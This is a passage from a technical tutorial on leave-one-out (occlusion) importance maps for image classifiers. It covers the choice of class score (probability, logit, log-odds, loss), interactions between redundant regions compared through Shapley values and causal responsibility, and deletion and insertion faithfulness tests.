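B still comes first, but its score is now only 1.6 times that of A. For one photograph and one class, using log-odds instead of probabilities changes the spacing between regions but never their ranking, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability does.

In terms of the logits, the log-odds are

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

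which is the class's own logit minus a combined logit of all its rivals. A common shift cancels out, so region C scores zero. Nor is there a flat part near 1: a patch that takes 10 off the axolotl's logit scores the full 10 nats. In a network that judges each class separately and lets several be true at once, the logit usually is the log-odds already, and the choice between them disappears.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces the weight of evidence to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits I. J. Good with making it popular from 1950. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, this equals the change in the log-odds when the evidence arrives. A score of 7.03 bits would mean that B's content is about 131 times as probable, given the rest of the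 picture, if the first class is correct. This interpretation holds only if the output without B is a proper average over what B could have contained, which Zintgraf's sampling aims to produce. With a grey square, the interpretation is only approximate.

Log-odds can also exaggerate a region's importance when the probability stays close to 1. A fall from 0.999999 to 0.9999 scores 6.6 bits, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which would usually change the answer, scores only 4.0. The first region may carry more evidence, but few users would care about losing it.

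A probability of exactly 1 makes the odds infinite, and single-precision arithmetic rounds any probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid infinite values by replacing $p$ with $(pN + 1)/(N + K)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $K$ the number of classes. This Laplace correction shrinks the scores of confident predictions. With 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, it turns a probability of 1 into 0.9992, and a fall from 0.99999 to 0.999 then scores 1.2 bits instead of 6.6. A user who has the logits can compute the log-odds from them and skip the correction.

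### Predicted class, true class or a named rival

Zeiler and Fergus mapped the correct class, while Yang et al. map the predicted one. The two maps differ only when the classifier is wrong, which is often when someone wants an explanation. Cai shows a tiger shark that a ResNet-18 misclassifies as a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlights the tail, and Cai suggests that the tail's resemblance to a hammerhead caused the error. A map for "tiger shark" would be useful for showing what supported the right answer, but it would not explain the mistake. Another reason Cai prefers the predicted class is that the true label is often unknown in practice.

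The class the user picks has to stay the same in every run. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" 0.90, and covering the face changes the result to 0.85 for "ball" and 0.05 for "dog". The face scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A program that records the highest probability in each run would subtract the 0.85 for "ball" instead and give the face a score of 0.05.

Some questions name two classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) separates "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". For the second question the natural score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which equals the difference between the two logits:

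$$\log \frac{p_c}{p_q} = z_c - z_q$$

The difference between two class scores doesn't depend on the other classes or on any shift common to both scores. In the example, the first class leads the second by 6, with A scoring 3 and B scoring 5. Against the third class, A still scores 3 but B scores 0. B therefore matters more than A to the first class's lead over the second, but removing it doesn't change the lead over the third.

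Comparing the first logit with the average of its rivals gives yet another answer. The first logit is 7 above the average of the other two. Removing A reduces this lead by 3 and removing B reduces it by 2.5, so A ranks first. With 1,000 classes, a rise of 5 in one rival's logit raises the average by only 0.005, so a region like B scores close to zero. The log-odds avoid this because they give most weight to the strongest rivals.

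Eriksson and colleagues measured how much the contrast matters on bird photographs where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. On average, the runner-up held 0.288 of the top two classes' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that a gradient map marked as favouring the runner-up. Its average share rose to 0.461 with a map made from the logit and to 0.759 with a map made from the probability. The test measures the balance between two classes, so it favours maps that take rivals into account. It shows that a logit map is a poor guide to why one of two close candidates won, but not which map is better for other purposes.

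In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found that neither probabilities nor logits worked better for every method. They trained networks to switch to a chosen class whenever a picture contained a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels caused the prediction. Across nine methods, those that build coarse maps from a late layer did better with probabilities, and those that add up gradients along a path did better with logits. The difference was smaller in the dataset with the most classes. They did not test occlusion, so the choice for leave-one-out has to depend on the question being asked.

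### Negative scores

A region can have a positive score on one scale and a negative score on another. Suppose removing region D, a patch of fur that the first two classes share, changes the logits from 8, 2 and 0 to 7, 0 and 0. D's logit score is +1 because the fur supports the first class. But the fur supports the second class more, so the first class's probability rises slightly to 0.998 when D is removed, and D's weight of evidence is −0.63 bits.

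Zintgraf and colleagues give a likely example of this. In a photograph that a network correctly labels "cockatoo", the face supports the label and parts of the body count against it. The runner-up is "white wolf", and they think the network takes those parts as evidence for the wolf. *What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) computes the weight of evidence for a classifier with seven kinds of skin lesion, and describes the negative regions as either background or features that several kinds share. Both explanations are interpretations of the maps, and a user can check them by making a second map for the suspected rival class. If the cockatoo explanation is right, those parts of the body should score positive for "white wolf".

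Probability maps barely show most negative scores when the classifier is confident. If the full input has a probability of 0.997, removing a region can raise it by at most 0.003, so no region can score below −0.003, while a positive score can reach 0.997. In a two-class classifier, the probability map for one class is the negative of the map for the other, so the second map adds no information.

### Relative drops and normalization

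To compare photographs, some users divide each drop by the original score. If covering the face lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.75 in one photograph and from 0.40 to 0.20 in another, the drop is 0.20 in both, but dividing by the original score gives about 0.21 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

| | From 0.95 to 0.75 | From 0.40 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |
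| Relative drop | 21% | 50% |
| Weight of evidence | 2.7 bits | 1.4 bits |

The two faces get equal scores under the plain difference, while the second scores higher under the relative drop and the first scores higher under the weight of evidence. Within one photograph, the relative drop ranks regions in the same order as the plain difference, since it divides every difference by the same number. The relative drop isn't meaningful for logits, because adding a constant to every logit changes it without changing the classifier's predictions. Removing A lowers the logit by 3 out of 8, or 38%, but after adding 5 to every logit, the same drop would be 3 out of 13, or 23%.

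Normalizing scores for display can mislead readers. Many programs stretch each map so that its highest value is 1, which gives a map with a top score of 0.002 the same bright colours as one that reaches 0.28. Dividing each score by the total is worse when scores have mixed signs: if two regions score 0.30 and −0.28, the total is 0.02 and the first region's share is 1,500%. Setting negative scores to zero removes the evidence against the class, and taking absolute values displays it as support. It is safer to keep the signs, use a different colour for each sign, and print the scale beside the map.

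### Using the loss

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual loss for classifiers is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, so the rise in loss after removing a region equals the fall in the log-probability of the true class. In the example, if the first class is correct, removing A raises the loss by 0.052 and removing B raises it by 0.311. This again ranks B above A, as the probabilities do.

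Covert and colleagues point out that a loss based on the true label shows whether a region makes the prediction more or less correct. Averaging the results over a labelled dataset shows which regions the classifier's performance depends on, provided that each region means the same thing in every example, like a column in a table. They also describe methods that measure the loss against the classifier's own original output. This needs no labels, but it counts any departure from that output as a loss, so a region that lowered the classifier's confidence can score as high as one that raised it.

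### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How far would the classifier's reported confidence fall? | Difference in probability |
| How strongly does the region favour this class over all others? | Difference in log-odds |
| Why this class and not that one? | Difference in the gap between the two logits |
| Does the region help the classifier to be right? | Rise in the loss on the true class |
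| What drives this one output, leaving rivals aside? | Difference in logit |

Log-odds are a good default for ranking regions by evidence. Printing the probabilities beside them shows whether the change matters in practice. If a service returns only probabilities, every choice in the table except the last is still possible, but rounding makes log-odds unreliable when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

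As a compromise for gradient maps, Cai proposes adding the logit to the log probability. This keeps the axolotl visible and accounts for competing classes. But like the logit, the sum is sensitive to shifts common to all classes, and when used for leave-one-out in the three-class example, it gives A 3.05 and B only 0.31.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a reporting checklist that asks for the exact output explained and for any change made to the scores before display. For a leave-one-out map, the following details are enough to reproduce this part of the procedure:

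- The score and its formula, including the base of any logarithm and any correction for probabilities of 0 or 1.
- The class, how the user chose it, and the rival if there is one.
- The logits or probabilities of the leading classes for the full input, so that a reader can see how close to the flat part of the softmax the prediction lies.
- The order of averaging and taking logarithms where patches overlap or replacements vary. Suppose a prediction starts at 0.999. If the two patches over one pixel leave 0.50 and 0.999, and those over another leave 0.75 and 0.76, the first pixel has the larger average drop in probability and the second has the larger average drop in log-odds.
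- Any clipping, absolute values, division or smoothing, and the range of the colour scale in the original units.

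## Redundant and interacting regions

Even with a perfect removal and a well-chosen class score, removing regions one at a time can misstate their importance. If two regions give the classifier the same evidence, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the score doesn't fall and both regions seem unimportant. If the classifier needs the two regions together, removing either one ruins the prediction, so each region gets full credit for it.

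### Two dogs and two wheels

Let $v(S)$ be the class score when the regions in the set $S$ are visible and a replacement covers the rest. Suppose that a photograph shows two dogs, that "dog" scores 0.95 when at least one of them is visible and 0.05 when neither is, and that the background makes no difference. The leave-one-out score of the first dog is

$$v(12) - v(2) = 0.95 - 0.95 = 0$$

and the second dog also scores 0. The map is blank, although covering both dogs at once lowers the score by 0.90. That drop, $v(12) - v(\varnothing)$, is the total effect of the two regions.

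Suppose a second photograph shows a bicycle, and "bicycle" scores 0.95 when both wheels are visible and 0.05 when only one or neither is. Each wheel has a leave-one-out score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The two scores add up to 1.80, twice the 0.90 drop from removing both wheels together.

The replacement here removes the dog completely, unlike the generator that redrew a car's wheel, and the classifier still has enough evidence without the dog. Bansal and colleagues' 53-pixel patch had almost no effect when it covered part of the white fence. This is probably a natural example of the same redundancy, since most of the fence stayed in view.

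Covert and colleagues prove that leave-one-out scores are the coefficients of an additive model fitted only to the full input and the inputs with one region missing. The fit uses no inputs with two regions missing. For the photograph without dogs, the additive model predicts 0.95 − 0 − 0 = 0.95, but the true score is 0.05. For the bicycle without wheels, it predicts 0.95 − 1.80 = −0.85, which cannot be a probability.

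### The Shapley value and the interaction

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how players in a game should divide a joint payoff. For a picture, the calculation starts with every region covered and uncovers them one at a time. A region's Shapley value is the rise in the class score when that region is uncovered, averaged over all possible orders (only two if there are two regions).

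| | Rise if uncovered first | Rise if uncovered second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dog | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Each wheel | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In both photographs, the Shapley values add up to the total effect of 0.90. The leave-one-out score is just the middle column, which gives the rise when the region appears last.

The exact difference between the two measures follows in two steps. The Shapley value of region 1 is

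$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(12) - v(2)\big]$$

and subtracting it from the leave-one-out score $s_1 = v(12) - v(2)$ leaves

$$s_1 - \phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The interaction $I$ is the joint effect of two regions minus the sum of their separate effects. For the dogs it is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, so the leave-one-out score is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. For the wheels it is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90, so the score is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Adding the identities for both regions shows that the leave-one-out scores sum to the total effect plus $I$, which is 0 for the dogs and 1.80 for the wheels.

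Shapley values alone also cannot show which photograph the classifier would still recognize after losing one region. The value is 0.45 both for a dog that the classifier can do without and for a wheel that it needs.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether the class score is a probability or log-odds. Suppose that each of two regions adds 3 to the lead of the top logit in a two-class classifier. The probability is 0.998 with both regions, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Each region scores 0.045, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.498, and the interaction is −0.408. In log-odds, each region scores 3, the total is 6 and the interaction is zero. Much of the apparent redundancy in a confident classifier's probability map may therefore come from the softmax. The dogs remain redundant in log-odds, because the score rises from −2.94 to 2.94 as soon as one dog is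 visible, and both leave-one-out scores are still 0.

### More than two regions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend the comparison to any number of regions. They measure the interaction within a group $S$ by its Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

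This is what the group contributes beyond everything its smaller subgroups already account for. For a single region it is the effect of uncovering that region alone, and for a pair it is $I$. They prove that leave-one-out gives a region the whole of every dividend it takes part in, while the Shapley value gives it an equal share:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \ni i} H(S), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{H(S)}{|S|}$$

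One example is a classifier that recognizes a study room. A book adds 3 to the score by itself, and the book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2. Leave-one-out gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, for a total of 9, although the three objects add only 5 to the score. The Shapley values are 3.67 for the book and 0.67 each for the desk and lamp, which add up to 5.

When there are three dogs and any one is enough, the dividends are 0.90 for each dog, −0.90 for each pair and 0.90 for all three. A dog's leave-one-out score is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.90 = 0, and its Shapley value is 0.90 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.30. With ten dogs, each Shapley value would be 0.09. When evidence is abundant, each region therefore looks weak on a Shapley map too, although the values still add up to the right total.

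Deng and colleagues propose that a fair method should assign a region's independent effect to that region alone, divide each interaction only among the regions involved, and count each interaction exactly once. Leave-one-out breaks the last rule because it counts an interaction among three regions three times. Copying a patch's score to every pixel in it breaks the other two rules as well, because each pixel is then credited with its neighbours' effects. Reporting one score for the whole patch avoids this problem. Interactions are still counted more than once, but this is an error only if someone reads the scores as shares of a total.

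### Does independence of the features help?

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single coalition (a set of visible features). This is accurate because occlusion measures only what a patch adds to all the other features. They also call the estimate for a patch $p$ "unbiased when the features outside p are independent of those inside" and biased otherwise. This conflicts with the identity, which contains only classifier outputs and no term for how features vary together in the data.

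An example from the same survey refutes the remark. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the input is (1, 1) and the replacement value is 0. Sarpong and Commey give the Shapley values as 1/2 and 1/2. Setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1. The interaction is 1, and each leave-one-out score exceeds the Shapley value by half of it. The result is the same whether or not the features are independent in the data.

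With a fixed replacement, nothing is random, so it means little to call an estimate unbiased. A more generous reading would draw the replacement from the data. Let both features be independent coin flips, worth 0 or 1, and average the output over the values of the removed features. Then $v(\varnothing) = 1/4$, $v(1) = v(2) = 1/2$ and $v(12) = 1$. The leave-one-out score is 1/2 and the Shapley value is 3/8, so they still differ.

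Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can also agree when the features are dependent. If the model adds the features, $f = x_1 + x_2$, and the replacement is 0, both methods give each feature a score of 1 at the input (1, 1), even if the two features always have equal values in the data. Correlation matters only when the replacement values depend on it, as in the earlier example of two pixels that always match. The interaction there is −0.5, which is why the leave-one-out scores are 0 and the Shapley values are 0.25. That interaction comes from the method of removal, since the classifier uses only one of the pixels.

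The two measures are guaranteed to agree if the region does not interact with any other region. They can also agree by chance, when several interactions cancel. If the replacement does not depend on the rest of the picture, the absence of interactions is a property of the classifier, so testing the data for independence cannot establish it.

### Axioms and costs

Covert and colleagues compare methods by five properties from game theory:

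- **Symmetry.** Two regions that add the same amount to every set of other regions get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A region that never adds anything scores zero.
- **Additivity.** The score for the sum of two models is the sum of the scores for each.
- **Marginalism.** If every region makes the same contributions in two models, its scores in the two models are equal.
- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the total effect.

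Leave-one-out has the first four properties but lacks efficiency. Only the Shapley value has all five. The dummy property guarantees that an irrelevant region scores zero, but a region that scores zero, such as one of the dogs, may still be relevant.

Sarpong and Commey use a partly different list of properties. It includes sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the reference differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Leave-one-out satisfies this. The rule does not apply to the picture with two dogs, which differs from the blank reference in two regions. Their table does not credit occlusion with consistency, the rule that a region's score must not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much to every set. By their own definition, occlusion should get this credit, because the leave-one-out score is one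 of those contributions.

Exact Shapley values satisfy efficiency, but computing them for $d$ regions takes $2^d$ runs, while leave-one-out takes $d + 1$. For the nine cells over the Doberman, that is 512 runs compared with 10. For 50 segments, it is about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ runs compared with 51, and the Shapley computation would take some 36,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

Sampling reduces the number of runs. A user can draw random orders, uncover the regions in each order and average each region's rises. With 50 segments, 100 orders take 100 × 49 runs for the partly covered pictures and two for the blank and full ones, or 4,902 in total. If two of the segments are the two dogs, each dog comes before the other in about half the orders and gains 0.90 each time. Its estimated value is then 0.45 with a standard error of 0.045, which is accurate enough to show that the dog matters.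 Regions with small effects would need more orders, because halving the error takes four times as many.

### When two causes are each enough

Courts often test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. This test fails when two causes are each sufficient, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. If two fires reach a house together and either would have destroyed it, removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so neither passes the test. Leave-one-out applies the "but for" test to input regions, and it fails on the two dogs for the same reason.

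Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause repairs the test by allowing a contingency, a change to something else before the test begins. If firefighters had put out one fire, the fate of the house would have depended on the other, so each fire counts as a cause. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply a simplified version to pixels. It works equally well for regions. A region is a cause of the predicted class if there is a set $W$ of other regions, called a witness, that meets two conditions:

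1. Covering $W$, or any part of it, leaves the predicted class unchanged.
2. Covering $W$ and the region together changes the predicted class.

For the first dog, the witness is the second dog. Condition 1 excludes irrelevant regions such as a curtain, which would otherwise count as a cause of "dog" because covering it along with both dogs changes the class.

Chockler and colleagues then assign each cause a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest witness. A wheel's smallest witness is empty, so its responsibility is 1. Each of two dogs has a responsibility of 1/2, each of three dogs 1/3, and the curtain has none. The measure ignores any drop in the class score that doesn't change the predicted class.

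In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measure sufficiency instead of necessity. They define an explanation as a set of pixels that produces the original class when all other pixels are masked, and that no longer does so if any pixel is removed from it. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. If we count regions instead of pixels, each dog is an explanation by itself and gets 1, while the wheels form one explanation together and get 1/2 each. This ranks the dogs above the wheels, the reverse of the 2021 measure's order.

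| Measure | Each dog | Each wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0.90 |
| Responsibility (2021) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sufficient responsibility (2024) | 1 | 1/2 |

The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper still computes $1/(k+1)$, so its output can differ from the value under the new definition, which it is meant to approximate. Anyone who reports "responsibility" should say which formula the program uses.

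Both definitions assume that regions are causally independent, meaning that covering one does not alter the pixels in another. In the 2024 paper, Chockler and colleagues argue that this holds for images. The pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated because the scene has structure, but masking some of them does not change the others. Regions can still interact to any degree inside the classifier, because the assumption only concerns what masking does to the pixels.

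Computing either measure exactly is intractable, so the researchers' program, ReX, approximates it. ReX splits the picture into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on the combinations of covered and visible rectangles. It keeps splitting the rectangles with high responsibility until they contain fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, it keeps one visible while dividing the other. It repeats the search from many random starting splits, averages the results and ranks the pixels. It then adds pixels to a blank picture in that order until the classifier gives the original class again. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the number of starting splits. The approximation assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles, which can be false in principle, although the researchers did not see this happen in practice.

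One of their test pictures shows a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. The responsibility map has a peak on each side of the person, with the stronger one around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for a ResNet-50 to classify the picture as a bus, while the front tyre is enough only with a small strip of the rear one. When a picture has redundant regions, a list of alternative explanations like this is more informative than a single score for each region.

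### Checking the total and removing pairs

A user who already has a leave-one-out map can check for interactions by running the classifier once more with every region covered. The difference between this output and the output for the full picture is the total effect, which the user can compare with the sum of the leave-one-out scores. If the regions do not overlap, a sum far below the total suggests redundancy, and a sum far above it suggests that the classifier needs some regions together. Small discrepancies mean little, because a fully covered picture is the least natural of all the inputs.

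Regions can interact even when their scores sum to the total effect, because opposite interactions can cancel. Suppose that in a photograph, the log-odds rise by 3 if at least one of two dogs is visible, and by another 3 only if both halves of a kennel sign are visible. Each dog scores 0 and each half of the sign scores 3, so the scores sum to 6, which is also the total effect.

Removing regions in pairs shows where the interaction is. If $s_{ij}$ is the drop after removing regions $i$ and $j$ together, then

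$$s_i + s_j - s_{ij}$$

is the interaction of the pair with everything else in view. The dogs give 0 + 0 − 0.90 = −0.90, and the wheels give 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.90. Fifty segments form 1,225 pairs, which is feasible. The 784 overlapping patches of the earlier example form 306,936. A person who can see two dogs in the photograph needs only one additional run, with both of them covered, but this depends on guessing which regions the classifier treats as equivalent.

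Testing pairs is not enough when three regions are redundant. With three dogs in the image, removing any two leaves one in view, so every single-region score and every pair score is zero. Testing triples would detect the redundancy, but it would take 19,600 runs for 50 segments and would still fail if there were a fourth dog.

### Keeping only one region

The opposite approach is to cover everything except one region and measure how far the class score rises above that of the blank picture:

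$$v(i) - v(\varnothing)$$

Scoring each region by keeping it alone takes as many runs as leave-one-out but makes the opposite errors, giving too much credit to redundant regions and too little to regions that work only together. Each dog scores 0.90, whether there are two dogs or ten, and each wheel scores 0 because one wheel is not enough for "bicycle". With two regions, the average of a region's keep-alone and leave-one-out scores is exactly its Shapley value, but this generally fails with more regions. With three dogs, for example, each dog's average is (0 + 0.90)/2 = 0.45, while its Shapley value is 0.30.

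The two scores are more useful side by side than averaged. A region that scores high on both is necessary and sufficient. If it scores high only when kept alone, other regions can replace it, and if it scores high only when removed, the classifier needs other regions as well. Two low scores usually mean that the classifier doesn't use the region, but a classifier that needs any two of three features of a face is an exception. Removing one feature leaves two, which is enough, and keeping only one is not enough, so all three score zero on both tests. Removing pairs would detect them, since each pair scores 0.90.

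The main drawback is that the picture the classifier receives is almost entirely grey (98% with 50 equal segments). Sridhar and colleagues found that missingness bias grows strongly with the share of the image removed, so a low score may mean only that the classifier cannot interpret a small patch of fur surrounded by grey.

### The smallest region that destroys or preserves a prediction

Instead of scoring each region, some methods search for one set of regions. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the best-known version in 2017 under the name meaningful perturbations. In the notation used here, it looks for the set $S$ that minimizes

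$$v(N \setminus S) + \lambda |S|$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions and $\lambda$ is the price of removing one more. The result is a small set whose removal destroys the prediction. The opposite search, for a small set that preserves the prediction, maximizes $v(S) - \lambda|S|$.

In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) call the first result the smallest susceptive region and the second the smallest evidential region. In their example picture of two dogs, a region containing one dog is evidential but not susceptive, because the other dog still supports the class. Applying both searches to the dogs and the wheels, with $\lambda$ below 0.45, gives the following sets.

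| | Smallest set that destroys the prediction | Smallest set that preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | Both dogs | Either dog |
| Two wheels | Either wheel | Both wheels |

Each search finds both regions in one case and chooses arbitrarily between them in the other. A user who sees only one highlighted wheel may conclude that the classifier ignored the other wheel. If the penalty per removed region is above 0.45, the total penalty for removing two dogs exceeds the 0.90 gain, and the search for a destructive set returns nothing.

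Lim and colleagues combine the two aims in RelEx, which looks for a sparse mask whose visible part keeps the class and whose hidden part does not. It adds a penalty of $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the hidden part alone gives the class. If the mask shows one dog, the hidden part still contains the other, and the penalty is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If it shows both dogs, the penalty is only 0.05. With suitable weights on the penalties, the search therefore finds both dogs and also both wheels, so we can no longer tell from the masks which picture contains redundant evidence and which contains evidence that works only in combination.

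An exact search must consider every set of regions, which is impractical when there are many. These methods therefore usually let the mask fade pixels partially and adjust it using the network's gradients. This requires access to the network and may not find the best mask. Fong and Vedaldi's later version fixes the mask's area in advance, so the user chooses that area instead of $\lambda$.

### Greedy selection

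A greedy search builds a set one region at a time. It starts with a blank picture, tries adding each region, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats this with the remaining regions. This takes $d(d+1)/2$ trials for $d$ regions, or 1,275 for 50 regions.

The rises add up to the total effect because each step starts where the previous one ended, so greedy selection satisfies efficiency. It violates symmetry, because in the two-dog photograph the first dog it tries gets 0.90 and the other gets 0, although they play identical roles. Greedy selection follows only one of the many orders that the Shapley value averages over. Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry but not efficiency.

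A greedy search that starts from a blank picture has a different problem with the wheels. Adding either wheel alone doesn't raise the score, so the score can't guide the first step toward a wheel. If a patch of road happens to raise the score by 0.01, the search adds the road first. A greedy search that removes regions from the full picture handles the wheels but has difficulty with the dogs, since removing either one has no effect.

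Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed LiMA, the greedy method in *Less is More*, with these cases in mind. The classical theory of greedy search concerns submodular functions, for which adding a region to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set within it. The two dogs meet this condition, but the two wheels don't. LiMA uses the same selection step without assuming the condition, and it allows for regions that repeat each other, need each other or count against the class. It also replaces the plain class score with a combination of four measures, including prediction confidence and the joint effect of the selected regions.

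LiMA builds its ranking from both ends, using weak candidates from the forward search to fill the bottom of the list. This makes it 1.6 times as fast as ordinary greedy search. Chen and colleagues also report that interactions between regions become more complex in larger models and in wrong predictions. If so, single removals are least informative for large models and wrong predictions, which people most want explained.

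### What a score of zero establishes

The zeros in the two-dog photograph are correct. Leave-one-out measures only whether a region was necessary when all the others were present, and neither dog was necessary while the other remained. Someone who wants to blur one bystander before sending a photograph to a classifier needs this information. If the bystander's score is zero, the blur will not change the class score. Someone relying on the Shapley value of 0.45 would wrongly expect it to change.

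Covert and colleagues regard the Shapley value as the most complete summary, but say that the shortcomings of other methods depend on the use. An engineer deciding which of fifty regions a camera can do without, losing only one at a time, has little use for the Shapley value's average over removal orders, which includes pictures that are mostly missing. The leave-one-out score compares two pictures that are both close to the original, and it needs no assumption about how to divide credit.

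A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one region while the others stay in place. If two regions both score zero, the classifier may still need at least one of them. A region that scores zero may also still influence the classifier's output. For example, if an X-ray carries the hospital's name in two corners and the classifier relies on it, removing either label alone may change nothing, and an auditor who tests only single removals would then miss the problem.

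Necessity also depends on how the user has divided the picture. A segment that contains both dogs scores 0.90, but if each dog has its own segment, both segments score 0. A report should say which region was removed and how, as in "covering the left dog alone does not change the score". It should not call the left dog unimportant unless covering it also leaves the score unchanged when the right dog is already covered.

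## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

An importance map is faithful if its scores match what the classifier depends on. Each leave-one-out score is the exact result of one experiment, which swaps one region for one replacement and leaves everything else in place, so repeating the experiment would give the same number. A user still needs to find out whether the map holds under other conditions, such as removing several regions together or using a different replacement. Tests of this range from running the classifier a few dozen more times to training dozens of new networks.

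### Deletion and insertion curves

To make a deletion curve, the user removes regions in order of importance score, highest first, without restoring any, and records the class score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the class score should drop sharply early on.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives "dog" a lead of −2 when the picture is blank, and making regions A, B, C and D visible raises this lead by 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. With all four visible, the lead is 4 and the probability of "dog" is 0.982. Removing each region alone lowers this probability by 0.251 for A, 0.101 for B, 0.029 for C and 0 for D. These drops are the leave-one-out scores.

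| Regions removed | Most relevant first | Random order (average) | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.887 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.677 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.405 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Area under the curve | 0.417 | 0.630 | 0.804 |

The random column is the control. Removing enough of any picture ruins the prediction, so a falling curve is weak evidence that the scores are right unless it falls faster than the curve for regions removed in random order.

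An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions, most relevant first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) define both the deletion and insertion curves for images in *RISE*. If both tests use the same replacement, insertion produces the same pictures as least-relevant-first deletion in reverse order, and the area in the example is again 0.804. Petsiuk and colleagues delete with a constant value but insert into a blurred picture, so their two tests give separate information. They warn that an oval patch of pixels restored on a plain background might look like a balloon. They avoid blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

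Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already extended deletion tests from black-and-white digits to colour photographs. They average the drop in the class score over all $L$ steps and all images:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. In the example the drops are 0, 0.251, 0.713, 0.863 and 0.863, so the AOPC is 0.538. A higher value is better. Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets, replacing the 100 top-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, which changed 15.7% of each picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the layers, did best, followed by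 Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network. Plain gradients did worst, and on one dataset they ranked the squares worse than chance.

Removing the most relevant regions first tests the top of the ranking, and removing the least relevant first tests the bottom. In the second test, the class score should stay flat, or rise while regions with negative scores are being removed. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the tests by subtracting the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area, which gives 0.804 − 0.417 = 0.387 in the example and zero for a random map. They note that Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but that later researchers did not adopt it.

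These curves depend only on the order of the regions. A map that kept the same order but used scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same curves. To check the sizes of the scores, the user can remove a fixed number of regions together and compare the drop with the sum of their scores. The scores of A and B add up to 0.352, but removing both causes a drop of 0.713, so the sizes predict joint effects poorly even though the order is perfect. The curves do detect redundancy. In the photograph of two dogs, every region ties at zero, so the order is arbitrary and the map does no better on average than a random one.

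*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on another black-box method, found that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. Patch size may therefore determine which of the two tests a leave-one-out map does well on. The paper prefers deletion because the first steps of that test stay close to the original picture.

### When the test uses the same replacement as the map

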